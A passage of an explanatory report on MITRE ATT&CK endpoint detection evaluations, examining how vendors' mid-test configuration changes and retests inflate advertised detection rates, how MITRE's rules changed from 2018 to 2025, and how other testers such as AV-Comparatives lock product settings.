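Palo Alto Networks claims that it needed no configuration changes or delays in what appears to be the 2024 round. It also claims that two-thirds of vendors, which would be about 13 of the 19 participants, detected less than half of the attack steps. If the second claim refers to the initial run, most vendors had a lot to gain from a second attempt. But Palo Alto Networks makes that claim while praising its own technique-level detections, so it may not be counting less detailed alerts.

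The 2025 round had 11 participants and an attack of 16 steps and 90 sub-steps. Sophos advertises "100% detection" for all 90 sub-steps, with technique detections for 86, and states in a footnote that the result comes from the configuration change run. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* is more open about this and labels its headline results "outcomes after configuration change". These include full analytic coverage "across all major attack steps". If Trend Micro counts a step as covered when any of its sub-steps is, 16 detections would be enough. In the APT29 round, Trend Micro had given its result both with and without changes.

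Cybereason claims to have detected all 90 sub-steps without any configuration changes. It also reports zero false positives, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in the protection test. Cybereason may have meant only the detection test. It also claims technique detections for all "meaningful" sub-steps, which leaves out any it considered irrelevant.

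VectorCertain, which sells a rival product, gives a much lower figure for blocking in the 2025 round. Its press release, *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (2026), attributes the 31 per cent to MITRE's "Pre-Configuration Protection Results". The 69-point difference between this figure and the 100 per cent protection that Trend Micro claims after changes does not measure the effect of the changes, because the press release counts sub-steps, and a product that blocks an attack early prevents the later sub-steps from taking place. VectorCertain also reports that every vendor scored zero against identity attacks in the second protection test. Forrester explains that MITRE dropped that test because it was hard to tell legitimate administration from an attack, so the blank results were not failures.

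Vendors' own before-and-after comparisons, such as Trend Micro's in the APT29 round, probably understate how much configuration changes raised the average participant's results. Vendors that made no changes have good reason to advertise their initial results, which are the same as their final ones, while vendors that improved greatly in the retest have reason to advertise only the second figure.

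### Does the order of vendors change?

Trend Micro described itself as one of the top two of 21 vendors in the APT29 round. Removing its one changed sub-step could lower its rank only if a rival had almost the same total. SentinelOne's rank in the 2020 round looks equally secure, because Shen and colleagues found that its product had full visibility and almost no modifiers.

The order is less certain below the top. Compare the product in the earlier example, which showed 139 sub-steps with a quality score of 60 per cent, with a second invented product that showed only 104 but had a quality score of 95 per cent:

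| Product | All visible sub-steps | Visible sub-steps with neither modifier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 139 | 83 |
| Second | 104 | 99 |

The first product leads the second by 35 sub-steps in the published results but trails it by 16 in the strict count. Its position in the initial run depends on how many of its 56 flagged sub-steps already had telemetry or only a late alert. The second product also has 5 flagged sub-steps, so its initial total could be as high as 104. The first product therefore certainly led the initial run only if more than 21 of its flagged sub-steps already had either.

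Configuration changes are more likely to alter rankings by analytic coverage than rankings by visibility, because vendors mostly used them to turn recorded data into alerts. They would affect a ranking by technique detections alone the most, since two-thirds of the detections that involved configuration changes in 2020 were technique detections.

In the 2025 round, Sophos and Cybereason both advertise detecting all 90 sub-steps, but Sophos's figure comes from the second run and Cybereason's from the first. The results are equal only if Sophos's product also detected all 90 in the first run, before any configuration changes.

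## How have the rules on configuration changes altered since 2018?

In every round from 2018 to 2025, MITRE let vendors change their products after the evaluation had started. Over those years it changed how it labelled the resulting detections, the time it set aside for changes, and how much of the earlier results readers could see. For 2026 it has promised "no vendor-controlled results", but it is unclear whether this will end configuration changes.

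MITRE Engenuity's general process page lists no stage for configuration changes, so most of what is known about their timing comes from vendors, whose accounts don't always agree.

| Round | When vendors could make changes | What MITRE repeated | Label | Result before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT3 (2018) | Unclear | Unclear | "Configuration change" | Sometimes visible as a separate detection |
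| APT29 (2019) | Third day | Unclear | "Configuration change", with a type | Sometimes visible as a separate detection |
| Carbanak and FIN7 (2020) | Probably after the second day | Missed steps, on request | One of three types | Sometimes visible as a separate detection |
| Wizard Spider and Sandworm (2022) | At any point, according to VMware | The missed portion, according to VMware | The same three types | Hidden if the change improved it |
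| Turla (2023) | Third day, according to Cynet | The entire attack, according to Cynet | "Configuration change" | Unclear |
| Ransomware and North Korea (2024) | A separate day after the detection tests | Steps that vendors wanted to redo | "Configuration change" | Probably visible, from a separate run |
| Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda (2025) | After the first run | Unclear | "Configuration change" | Visible, from a separate run |
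| Enterprise 2026 | Not announced in March | Not announced in March | Not announced in March | Not announced in March |

### The first two rounds

MITRE used the label from the start. The first seven vendors' results came out on 29 November 2018, according to MITRE's *APT3 Evaluation*. They included results for Endgame, which joined Elastic the following year. In one sub-step of Endgame's test, MITRE's team ran a command to look up a Windows registry key. Endgame's product recorded the command and also raised an alert because several such commands had run within a set period.

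MITRE labelled the alert "configuration change", "delayed" and "tainted", but labelled the telemetry only "tainted". "Tainted" meant that the product had linked the event to an earlier alert. The labels showed that the product had recorded the command without the configuration change, but they did not specify the type of change, such as a new rule or a new data source.

For that round, MITRE invited vendors to install and configure their products and to take part on the defending side, according to Elastic's *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context*, which Endgame originally published. Endgame thought this sensible, because the products are hard to learn and MITRE had enough to do, but it also asked whether such a test evaluates the tool or the team. MITRE did restrict blocking features. Microsoft's *Insights from the MITRE ATT&CK-based evaluation of Windows Defender ATP* (2018)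 lists those that had to be off, including antivirus, exploit protection and network protection.

The first round also had a loophole unrelated to retests. Five more vendors joined later, and MITRE released their results one at a time until October 2019. They presumably took the test after the first seven sets of results were public, so they could read how MITRE had carried out each sub-step and which sub-steps other products had missed. If a vendor used this information to write a rule before its initial run, the resulting detection carried no label. MITRE released the APT29 results for all 21 products together, which largely closed this loophole.

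By the APT29 round, MITRE had added the type of change to its configuration change label, so readers could tell a change to detection from a change to the display. According to Kaspersky, vendors were allowed to tune their products on the third day. It was also easy to separate out the results from before the changes, so Trend Micro could advertise itself as the leader in detection "based on initial product configurations".

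### The 2020 and 2022 rounds

For the Carbanak and FIN7 round, MITRE removed the parts of the evaluation that depended heavily on people, according to CyCraft. In the APT29 round, it had given vendors credit for detections by their human analysts, which CyCraft says caused too much controversy. MITRE also dropped two labels, "host interrogation" and "residual artifacts", for evidence that someone had to retrieve or examine by hand.

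This concerned only who made the detection and did not limit configuration changes. A vendor no longer earned a detection when an analyst spotted the attack during the initial run, but it could still earn one if an engineer wrote a rule afterwards.

MITRE probably ran both the Carbanak and FIN7 attacks before it allowed configuration changes. Trend Micro puts Carbanak on the first day and FIN7 on the second, and OpenText altered its rules between the second and third days. Jiang explains that MITRE labelled any new detection from a retest with the type of change made. CyCraft adds that MITRE began to publish the kind of data behind each detection, which helped readers see what a product had relied on.

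In 2022, MITRE began to keep only the richest detection for each sub-step. It also dropped its count of detections because, as Shen and colleagues note, the count would now always equal visibility. IT-Administrator points out that the earlier detection counts could exceed 100% when converted to a percentage. The new rule fixed that problem but also removed evidence about the initial run.

### A separate day and a separate run

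In 2022, VMware described a retest of only the missed portion of the attack. For the later Turla round, Cynet describes a retest of the whole attack. If both are right, the rules became more generous to vendors, but the retest also gave better evidence about the altered product. Neither company was setting out the formal rules, though, so the difference may only be loose wording.

In 2024, vendors had a separate day for changes, when they could add rules, gather more telemetry or alter the display, according to Forrester. These match the three types of change from 2020. Palo Alto Networks describes redoing steps rather than the whole attack.

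Palo Alto Networks also says that the 2024 evaluation ran for several days without breaks, unlike the separate stages of earlier years. That would have left vendors less opportunity to make changes between scenarios, but the company says MITRE chose the format to see whether products could connect events over time.

The meaning of the "delayed" label may have changed since 2020. MITRE's example that year was slow processing by a machine-learning system, but Palo Alto Networks defines a delayed detection as one that needed manual work by a person. Totals of delayed detections across these rounds may therefore combine two kinds of delay.

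ESET's references to a "config change run" suggest that MITRE has recorded results from reconfigured products separately since 2024. For 2025, IT-Administrator was able to exclude every detection that followed a configuration change. Without those detections, three of the 11 products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps, while the median product detected 33 and the lowest 10. IT-Administrator counted only tactic and technique detections, not general alerts, so analytic coverage before the changes may have been higher.

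Vendors still changed their configurations in that round. Exabeam describes teams that spend months preparing and then reconfigure their products during the test. In its 2025 announcement, MITRE still called its approach "purple-teaming", the security industry's term for exercises in which attackers and defenders work together. In such exercises, it is normal to repeat an attack after fixing the defence.

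### Did the changes carry over into the protection test?

A rule written after the detection test is most useful in the protection test if both tests use the same attack. Shen and colleagues found that four of the nine protection tests in 2022 consisted of steps that had formed one continuous attack on the same machine in the detection test.

If the detection test came first, as it did in 2024, vendors knew exactly what they had to block before the protection test began. The protection results still had no label for configuration changes, so a reader could not tell whether a product had blocked a step with a rule written a day earlier.

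The 2022 results give little sign that vendors exploited this. Only 12 of 22 products blocked the fourth test, in which MITRE's team copied data from the hard disk and the registry. Perhaps MITRE did not allow new rules. Vendors may also have chosen not to block these actions, since administrators perform similar ones for good reasons.

In 2024, changes to the product probably did carry over, as CyberScoop's account suggests, although neither Forrester nor Palo Alto Networks settles the point.

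The benefit was probably smaller than it would have been in 2022. Forrester reports that MITRE used a separate attack plan for the protection tests, although both plans involved ransomware. MITRE also broke the attack into short sequences of related actions, so a product could not pass everything by blocking the first step. A rule aimed at one command from the detection test would have helped only if that command was used again. A broader change, such as turning on a new data source, could have helped more.

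For 2025, MITRE appears to have recorded protection results both before and after vendors made changes. VectorCertain's press release cites "Pre-Configuration Protection Results", while Trend Micro advertised protection results from after its changes. Both companies have something to sell, but together their statements suggest that vendors could repeat the protection tests, too, after changing their products. If so, readers could compare the two sets of protection results, which the 2022 data did not allow.

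### Were the rules tightened?

MITRE tightened the evaluation more than the rules on configuration changes. The vendors and analysts who describe the rounds up to 2025 mention no limit on the number of changes, no ban on any type of change, and no requirement that vendors include the changes in the products they sell.

The clearest restriction is on timing. VMware claimed that vendors could ask for a retest at any point during the 2022 evaluation, whereas in 2024 they had a set day. This may not have been much of a restriction, since Kaspersky had already described changes on a particular day in the APT29 round, and a whole day gives a vendor plenty of time to write rules.

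The labelling improved, though not steadily. With the types introduced by the APT29 round, readers could learn more about what a vendor had done. The 2022 rule to record only the best detection then made the initial result harder to recover, and the separate run later made it easier again. A separate run is the better solution because it also shows the steps the product missed.

Other reforms made it harder for vendors to benefit from configuration changes, but did not forbid them. From 2024, MITRE counted false positives and total alerts, so a vendor that set its product to react to everything would do worse on those measures. The separate plan for the protection tests similarly made narrow rules less useful. But in 2025 a vendor could still watch the attack, write a rule for it and receive a detection in the second run.

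These reforms also make it risky to infer a trend from the results. Shen and colleagues complain that MITRE changed its categories, modifiers and measures from year to year and did not map most of the old categories to the new ones. If a vendor had fewer flagged detections in 2022 than in 2020, it may have needed fewer changes, or the number may have fallen because MITRE had begun to record fewer detections.

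### Falling participation

MITRE redesigned the evaluation for 2026 after losing almost two-thirds of its participants in two years. Twelve vendors took part in the APT3 round, rising to 21, 29 and 30 in the next three rounds. AMTSO's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023), a listing by a standards body for security software tests, names 31 vendors for the Turla round. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* gives 19 for 2024 and 11 for 2025.

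Some of the largest vendors left. IT-Administrator reports that Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June 2025, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, saying they were prioritising their own resources. Forrester also thinks vendors put their own product work first, probably because of investment in other areas and market conditions. Trifiletti, writing for MITRE, attributes the variation to the programme's "natural tempo" and to how vendors balance their products against market needs.

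The rules on configuration changes don't appear in any of these explanations. Exabeam comes closest by listing changes during the test among the demands on engineers' time. It also argues that a bad result means months of damage control, because many customers believe what vendors claim about the results. That would give a vendor a reason not to take part whether the rules were strict or lenient.

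Palo Alto Networks praised the 2024 round for its "much higher degree of rigor" nine months before it withdrew. This is weak evidence that tougher testing did not drive the company out, because it was also advertising its results in that round.

### What MITRE has announced for 2026

MITRE started planning the 2026 round before it published the 2025 results. Trifiletti writes that MITRE invited outsiders to join forums and advisory councils and help shape the exercises, objectives and measures. In February 2026, according to IT-Administrator, MITRE set up an advisory council to keep the programme viable in the long term.

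The promise about vendors came the following month in *RSAC Conference 2026*, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's schedule of events at a security conference in San Francisco. The schedule advertised an information session on 24 March and said the new round would use "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". It did not define either phrase or mention configuration changes.

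Read strictly, the promise would rule out retests of altered products, because a vendor that rewrites its rules after seeing the attack has much control over the result. But the promise may refer to the percentages in advertisements, which vendors have so far calculated themselves. In that case, MITRE could calculate the percentages itself and leave the retests unchanged.

It could also mean a smaller role for vendors when MITRE finalises the results. Endgame called that process "collaborative" in 2018 and said the published notes reflected its disagreements with MITRE over whether some results were gaps. Vendors could lose that role and still be free to change their products during the test.

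A scoring framework would be new for MITRE, which has told readers on its website that there are "no scores, rankings, or ratings". Until now it has labelled detections that followed a configuration change and left readers to decide how much they count. If MITRE introduces scores and keeps configuration changes, it will have to decide how much credit to give these detections. In the invented attack of ten sub-steps, a new rule raised analytic coverage from 50 to 60 per cent. A score based on analytic coverage would be 60 if MITRE gave full credit for the changed detection, 55 if it gave half, and 50 if it gave none.

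An IT-Administrator article published after the advisory council was founded still describes configuration changes as allowed and only flagged. But its figures come from the 2025 round, so it may be describing the old rules. Vendors have signed up for the new round, including the security company Field Effect (2026), which announced on 4 May that it would take part for the second time.

MITRE released the 2024 results in December and planned the same for 2025. If it keeps to that timetable, the first 2026 results will appear in December 2026. If they include a second run for altered products, or a "configuration change" label on any detection, configuration changes have continued. If they include neither, it will be unclear whether MITRE banned the changes or simply stopped labelling them.

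## What does a detection show when the vendor has tuned the product for the test?

A customer who reads a detection rate may want to know whether the product catches the attack as normally installed, or whether someone could make it catch the attack once they knew what to look for. Other customers may care most about variants, in which an intruder pursues the same aim with a different command or tool. A product can do well in one of these respects and badly in the others.

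IT-Administrator argues that a detection obtained through a configuration change shows only that the vendor can adjust the product to an attack it knows. That helps a customer whose own staff or service provider can and will make the same adjustment. Other customers have to rely on the product as delivered.

The overall result of a round can depend on which detections are counted. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) puts the average result in the 2025 round at almost 100 per cent. IT-Administrator's median, mentioned earlier, was 33 of 90 sub-steps because it leaves out general alerts as well as changed detections.

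MITRE's initial run is the best evidence about the product as installed, although vendors tune for that run too. The retest shows what the product can do once the vendor knows the attack. Neither run tests the product against variants of the attack, because the retest repeats steps the vendor has already watched. The 2024 protection test came closer to testing variants because it used a separate attack plan, and CyberScoop reports that the vendors had not seen its malicious activities before. But it measured blocking, not detection, and a single result from an altered product cannot show how much the alterations contributed.

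Results against variants can differ greatly. One ATT&CK technique, "Archive Collected Data", covers packing files together before stealing them. Shen and colleagues found that every product recorded it in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in 2022. They conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry it out by completely different procedures. They also found that AhnLab's product was inconsistent in the 2020 round, raising alarms on some files that PowerShell downloaded but missing others from the same address.

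### A worked example

In a hypothetical attack of 100 sub-steps, a product catches 70 in the initial run and 90 after the vendor's changes. Of the 20 gains, 8 come from a log source the vendor switched on and 12 come from rules it wrote for the commands it had observed. When a tester then runs a variant of the attack, 3 of the 12 new rules catch it, and the detections that don't depend on the new rules work as before.

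| What the tester runs | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The original attack, product as installed | 70 | 70% |
| The original attack, altered product | 70 + 8 + 12 | 90% |
| The variant, altered product | 70 + 8 + 3 | 81% |

A gain of 20 percentage points is large but plausible. Cynet reports that an unnamed competitor in the 2023 round went from 78 to 98 per cent analytic coverage after configuration changes.

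In the example, 11 of the 20 gains remain under the variant, and 8 of those 11 come from the log source. A log source records whatever passes through it, so it usually still works when an intruder changes a command. It fails only if the intruder finds a method that leaves no trace there. A rule written for one command doesn't tolerate such changes unless its author deliberately designed it to.

The 81 per cent figure depends on how well the vendor wrote the 12 rules. If none of them caught the variant, coverage would be 78 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 per cent. A reader with MITRE's labels for the type of change could work out that range but not where the product falls within it, because a narrow rule and a broad one produce the same detection in the retest.

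Research on public rules gives a rough idea of how many of the 12 rules might fail. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 widely used detection rules and found that simple variations could get past at least 44 per cent of them. At that rate, at best about 7 of the 12 rules would hold and coverage would be 85 per cent. The vendor's failure rate could be lower, because the researchers were looking for variations that would get through, which an ordinary intruder may not do. It could also be higher, because many contributors had been able to review and improve the public rules, whereas a vendor may have to write its rules overnight.

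### Arguments for crediting changed detections

Supporters of retests can point out that the exercise is meant to improve products. In an interview on the podcast *The Hacker Mind* (Vamosi, 2021), Frank Duff of MITRE Engenuity describes how ATT&CK grew out of exercises inside MITRE. Attackers tested the organisation's own defences every other month, and the defenders used ATT&CK to show what they had improved since the last attack. Duff recommends running the same adversary repeatedly and watching for incremental improvement. By this reasoning, an evaluation without a retest would be incomplete because nobody would learn whether the vendor's fix worked.

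Opponents can accept all of this and still object to including retest results in the published total. The vendor learns just as much from the retest if MITRE reports its result separately from the initial detection rate. VMware, the harshest critic among the vendors, concedes that there is "nothing wrong with an active threat-informed defense exercise", but objects that vendors advertise the outcome as the normal performance of their products.

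Another argument is that default settings are no more realistic than tuned ones, because customers tune their products too. Forrester notes that MITRE's test leaves out some of the tuning that happens over time, as an organisation collects data on what its users usually do. The test also leaves out restrictions on user accounts. A product in a newly built test network may therefore do worse than the same product after a year at a bank.

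However, customers often need the opposite kind of tuning, to reduce false alarms. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of revisions to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. In one case, maintainers excluded a standard Windows program from a rule against password theft because the program had been triggering it.

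Sigma's maintainers write rules for many organisations, so their revisions are only indirect evidence of what a single customer does. But customers face the same pressure from false alarms. They tune mostly to get fewer alerts, while the vendors in MITRE's evaluations made changes to get more detections. Customer tuning is therefore a poor reason to assume that customers would end up with the vendor's test settings.

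The argument from available data is stronger. When a new rule works on events the product was already recording, a customer learns that the sensor is good enough and only the rule was missing. Customers with capable staff can write rules themselves but cannot rebuild a vendor's sensor. In the worked example, such a customer would learn more about the product's potential from the 12 new rules than from 12 blank results.

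In earlier rounds, readers could often get the same information from a telemetry result, without a retest. MITRE dropped the telemetry category in 2024, so a successful retest after a rule change became more informative. Palo Alto Networks says MITRE dropped the category to prioritize detections that analysts can act on.

Supporters also argue that a fault in the set-up should not hide what a product can do. If an engineer forgot to connect the sensor on one server, the product would miss everything that happened there, but the missed sub-steps would reveal little about the product. Even Cynet, which thinks retests make no sense as a model of real attacks, grants that they let a team correct its configuration mistakes.

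Customers also make configuration mistakes, probably more often than the vendor's own engineers. If specialists who have prepared for months still leave a sensor disconnected, the product may be hard to install correctly, and a buyer would want to know that. MITRE could also catch many of these faults by checking before the attack that every sensor is reporting, without telling the vendor anything about the attack.

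### Arguments against crediting them

The simplest objection is that a defender cannot ask an intruder to repeat a step. In the worked example, a real intruder would have got 30 sub-steps past the product, whatever the vendor did the next day. If one of those sub-steps was stealing an administrator's password, the intruder could already be using it on other machines while the vendor wrote a rule.

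The reply is that a rule written after an attack on one company can protect the next, because a vendor has many customers and intruders reuse their methods. Duff says in the podcast that organisations that cannot defend against past attacks have no business worrying about future ones. But a new rule protects other customers only if the vendor releases it to them, and ESET had not decided whether to include its new detections in a future version of its product. A buyer would have to ask the vendor which changes it had released, because the configuration change label doesn't show this.

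Critics also object that, in a retest, the vendor can tune the product to the same attack used to test it. Shen and colleagues warn that when defenders know the attack in advance, they can make ad hoc adjustments, and the emulation then cannot show how the product would perform against real threats. Researchers in statistics and machine learning avoid the same problem by building a model on one set of data and testing it on another. If they used the same data for both, a model that had only memorised its examples would look as good as one that had found a general pattern.

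Defenders of retests can answer that engineers normally write a detection rule after reading a report on an attack and working out what traces it left. They can rarely anticipate a method that nobody has used. That is a good defence of the vendor's work, but the retest still doesn't test the rule's general value. Testing that would require an attack that whoever wrote the rule had not seen.

Narrow rules make the problem worse. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) argues that attackers keep changing techniques, and fixed rules fail when they do. It proposes a system that takes an existing rule, identifies which other techniques an attacker could use in the customer's network, and uses a language model to write rules for those techniques. Such a system would be of little use if rules written for observed attacks already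 generally covered the variants.

Some rules written after an attack are broad. An experienced engineer may look past the exact command and write a rule for the behaviour that any version of the attack would need. In the worked example, 3 of the 12 rules were this broad. A detection made after a configuration change is therefore some evidence of what the product could do, and stronger evidence if the change added a new log source, but it is weak evidence of what the product would have done for a customer on the day of the attack.

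### The cost of a broad rule

Broad rules tend to have a price, because the behaviour they look for also occurs in ordinary work. Suppose one of the vendor's new rules catches the variant but also fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless events. If a customer's machines produce 5 million harmless events a day, the calculation is:

5,000,000 / 10,000 = 500 false alerts a day

The rule ignores 99.99 per cent of harmless events, but if an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, 500 alerts take almost 42 hours, more than five people can handle in an eight-hour day. In a small test network with 2,000 harmless events a day, the same rule would raise a false alert about once every five days, so the vendor could go through the whole evaluation without noticing a problem.

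The effect of 500 more alerts depends on how many the customer already receives. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre (a team that monitors an organisation's networks) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Real attacks caused 0.01 per cent of these alerts. Another 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. On the centre's quietest day, one such rule would add 2 per cent to the number of alerts, and twelve such rules would add 25 per cent.

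A customer who cannot cope with the alerts may switch off the noisy rules. If those are the three rules that catch the variant, coverage of the variant falls from 81 back to 78 per cent. The customer could instead keep the rules and add exclusions, but these can create new gaps. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the Sigma exclusions that depend on a file path. They also found no evidence that maintainers withdrew an exclusion sooner when its rule was the collection's only one for a technique.

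In a December 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 73 per cent of respondents named false alarms as their greatest challenge, up from 64 per cent a year earlier, according to IT-Administrator. A detection rate does not measure false alarms, so a vendor that makes its product more sensitive for a test can raise its rate without revealing the extra false alarms that customers' security teams may have to handle.

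### Tuning before the test

Even if MITRE banned every change during the evaluation, it would still be testing products that vendors had spent months preparing for a named adversary. After the 2022 round, VMware complained that many competitors had submitted configurations "highly engineered toward success". It said these settings were so aggressive that they would overwhelm an analyst with unnecessary alerts. VMware says it used default policies available to any customer, but it was advertising that choice and offers no measurements of its competitors' false alerts.

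Chelmo (2026) makes a similar accusation in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*. He is a marketing director at Exabeam, and the "MITRE Mode" mentioned earlier is his term. He claims that many vendors in the 2023 round added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to their threat intelligence, the data that products use to recognise known threats. He also reports accusations that vendors used settings that consumed more computing power than a real business would accept. Chelmo names no vendors and gives no evidence for the leak. But Exabeam relies on data from all the EDR vendors, so it has less to gain than VMware from making them look bad.

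If the claim about the leaked tool is true, the problem is worse than most configuration changes, because a product that recognised MITRE's tool would score detections in the initial run, without any modifier. Those detections would not help against an intruder who used different tools. If 20 of the 70 initial detections in the worked example came from recognising the tester's tools, the product as installed would catch only 50 sub-steps against such an intruder. MITRE would still publish 70, even if it banned all changes during the test.

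Two replies described earlier concern how far vendors can prepare. Lex Crumpton of MITRE points out that vendors don't know which techniques the testers will choose, and Kaspersky points out that there are many ways to carry out each technique.

Crumpton's point is weaker if the list of likely techniques is short. In Vamosi's podcast, Duff mentions 60 techniques that APT29 was known to use, out of more than 200 in the catalogue. Shen and colleagues count 53 techniques in the APT29 round. Duff may have meant 60 only as an illustration, and the catalogue changed between the round and the interview, so the two lists may not match closely. But if most of the 53 were among the 60, a vendor that prepared for all 60 would have wasted little effort.

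Kaspersky's point is more convincing. A vendor may correctly expect MITRE's team to steal passwords but not know which program or command they will use. To be safe, it has to write broad rules or make existing ones more sensitive. Such tuning before the test is therefore more likely to catch variants than a change made after the attack, but also more likely to produce false alarms. The FireEye login setting described earlier is an extreme example of both.

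The published configuration pages are of limited help, because a customer who copies an aggressive configuration gets its false alerts along with its detections. Chelmo suggests that MITRE should instead test an ordinary copy bought from a reseller and measure how much each product slows down the machines. Testing a purchased copy would largely keep special versions out of the evaluation, although a vendor could still change the default settings for all its customers shortly before the test.

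### False positives as a check on tuning

Until MITRE began counting false positives in 2024, vendors could make their products as sensitive as they liked without penalty in the published results. Forrester writes that some had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, and that setting products to alert on everything had skewed earlier results.

In 2024, MITRE also added harmless background activity to the test and published the number and severity of each product's alerts. Palo Alto Networks says that vendors had to avoid alerting on 20 harmless actions. Some of this activity closely resembled an attack. For example, MITRE generated some of it with AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers that attackers also use. A product that raised an alert whenever AppleScript ran would now get a false positive as well as a detection.

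The new counts exposed some extreme settings. William Booth, the general manager of the evaluations, told CyberScoop that certain vendors detected 100 per cent of the attack but also had a false positive rate of 90 per cent. Under the earlier rules, readers would have seen only the detection rate. If Booth meant the share of harmless actions that triggered an alert, that would be 18 out of 20. Such a product would be only about 1.1 times as likely to raise an alert on an attacker's action as on one of MITRE's harmless ones (100 / 90), so an analyst would learn almost nothing from its alerts.

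The numbers of alerts were just as uneven. In a later analysis of the same round, Forrester reports that one vendor raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios. One vendor had over 5,000 alerts of high or critical severity, while others had fewer than 10. ThreatDown, a participating vendor, compares its 504 alerts with an average of more than 60,520 for all 19 vendors. That comparison overstates ThreatDown's advantage, because a single vendor accounts for over a million of the roughly 1.15 million alerts in total (19 times 60,520). The other 18 averaged at most about 8,300.

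Forrester also estimates the cost of storing the alerts if the LockBit ransomware hit 10,000 machines. The cost ranges from less than one cent to 471 dollars, depending on the product. Even the higher figure is trivial for a company of that size, but the difference in workload is huge. At Forrester's assumed price of 30 cents per gigabyte and one kilobyte per alert, the lowest cost corresponds to 2 alerts per machine and the highest to about 157,000.

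These measures made oversensitive settings more embarrassing but did not stop vendors from using them. Techzine reports that in 2024 vendors still devised settings to match MITRE's criteria instead of using versions that would work in practice, and that some turned all kinds of background noise into alerts. MITRE published false positives beside the detections but did not subtract them, so a vendor could accept a poor result on false alarms and still advertise full detection.

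In 2025, MITRE said it had shifted the detection test towards reliable alerts with enough context for analysts to act on. It also added a protection test consisting only of harmless activity, and three vendors blocked some of that activity. IT-Administrator counts 40 false positives in the 2025 round's two detection scenarios. One vendor in the top third for detection had 12 of them, and two with below-average detection had nine each. The three products that detected 89 or 90 sub-steps without configuration changes had none.

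High detection therefore does not require constant false alarms, at least in MITRE's test network. Cybereason also claims full coverage for 2024, with no configuration changes and no false positives. CrowdStrike claims full detection and no false positives for 2025. Its president, Michael Sentonas, told TechSpective that a product set to detect and block everything to game the test would be unusable in a real company. He was promoting his own product's results, but his point is consistent with Booth's findings from the previous year.

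A low number of alerts is weaker evidence of accurate detection than a low number of false positives. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful of alerts per scenario in 2025, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. It explains that the vendors with few alerts were not necessarily detecting less, because products increasingly combine related alerts into a single case. A vendor can reduce its total this way without making any of its rules more accurate.

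Even a perfect result on false positives covers very little of what happens in a real company. According to IT-Administrator, Martin Zugec of the vendor Bitdefender warns that MITRE's harmless actions, which he calls "booby traps", represent only a fraction of the possible false alarms. Over 20 ordinary events, the rule that fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless events has about a 0.2 per cent chance of raising any false alert, yet it would give the customer in the example 500 false alerts a day. MITRE chooses actions that resemble attacks, so they should expose a bad rule more often than 20 random events would, but they cannot provide a false-alarm rate that a customer could apply to its own network. IT-Administrator notes that the test network also lacks the old systems and long lists of exceptions that cause most of the trouble in established companies.

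Configuration changes could weaken this check as well. A vendor that saw which harmless actions triggered its product in the initial run could write exclusions for exactly those actions. If MITRE used the same actions in the retest, the false positives would disappear from the results, but the product would still produce just as many for a customer whose staff did slightly different things.

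## How do other testing programmes handle tuned products?

Other testers also let vendors adjust their products, but some lock the settings before the attack begins, and one publishes the tuned result alongside one from plainer settings. Their rules differ on who sets the configuration, when it is locked, whether readers can see it, and what the vendor may do after its product misses something.

### Final settings and an unannounced attack

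The test most similar to MITRE's detection test comes from AV-Comparatives, a test laboratory in Innsbruck. *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the lab's report on a Bitdefender product, sets out the rules. In March 2026 the testers carried out a 14-step attack, from a phishing e-mail to the theft of login credentials, with blocking switched off, as in MITRE's test. The lab's explanation for this is that nobody can reliably write one piece of malware that gets past every product, and that using different malware for each product would make the comparison less fair.

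The vendor requests any changes to the default settings, and the lab applies them together with the vendor's engineers. The vendor then confirms the configuration, which is final once the test starts. If the product malfunctions, for example by blocking an action it should only report, the lab counts what it observed. The lab may repeat a test in rare cases, such as when its own network has a fault. It dates this policy from 2027, so it may have treated product faults more leniently in 2026.

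A vendor therefore cannot earn a detection with a rule written overnight. It also knows less beforehand than in MITRE's evaluations, because AV-Comparatives doesn't tell vendors which attacker it will model, which techniques it will use or in what order. The 2026 attack drew on the methods of at least five groups, including APT29 and FIN7, without imitating any one of them. Returning vendors can study the techniques listed in the previous report, but the lab says future attacks will not be identical.

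The lab protects its false-alarm test in a similar way. It runs five harmless scenarios separately from the attack, varies them slightly each time and reveals details only when a product fails one. This makes it hard for a vendor to write exclusions for those exact actions. Bitdefender's product handled four of the five correctly.

AV-Comparatives also expects settings to be practical for a real company. If a configuration noticeably slows the machines, AV-Comparatives will mention it in the report. That would at least expose settings as demanding as those Chelmo complained about in MITRE's evaluations.

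The pass mark is low. A product must provide visibility of two-thirds of the steps (10 of 14) and connect events from different stages of the attack. It may raise alerts in up to three of the five harmless scenarios. Telemetry counts as much as an alert, so writing narrow rules for data the product already records does little to help a vendor earn the certificate. Bitdefender's product recorded all 14 steps and raised alerts on 11, and the report shows the two results separately.

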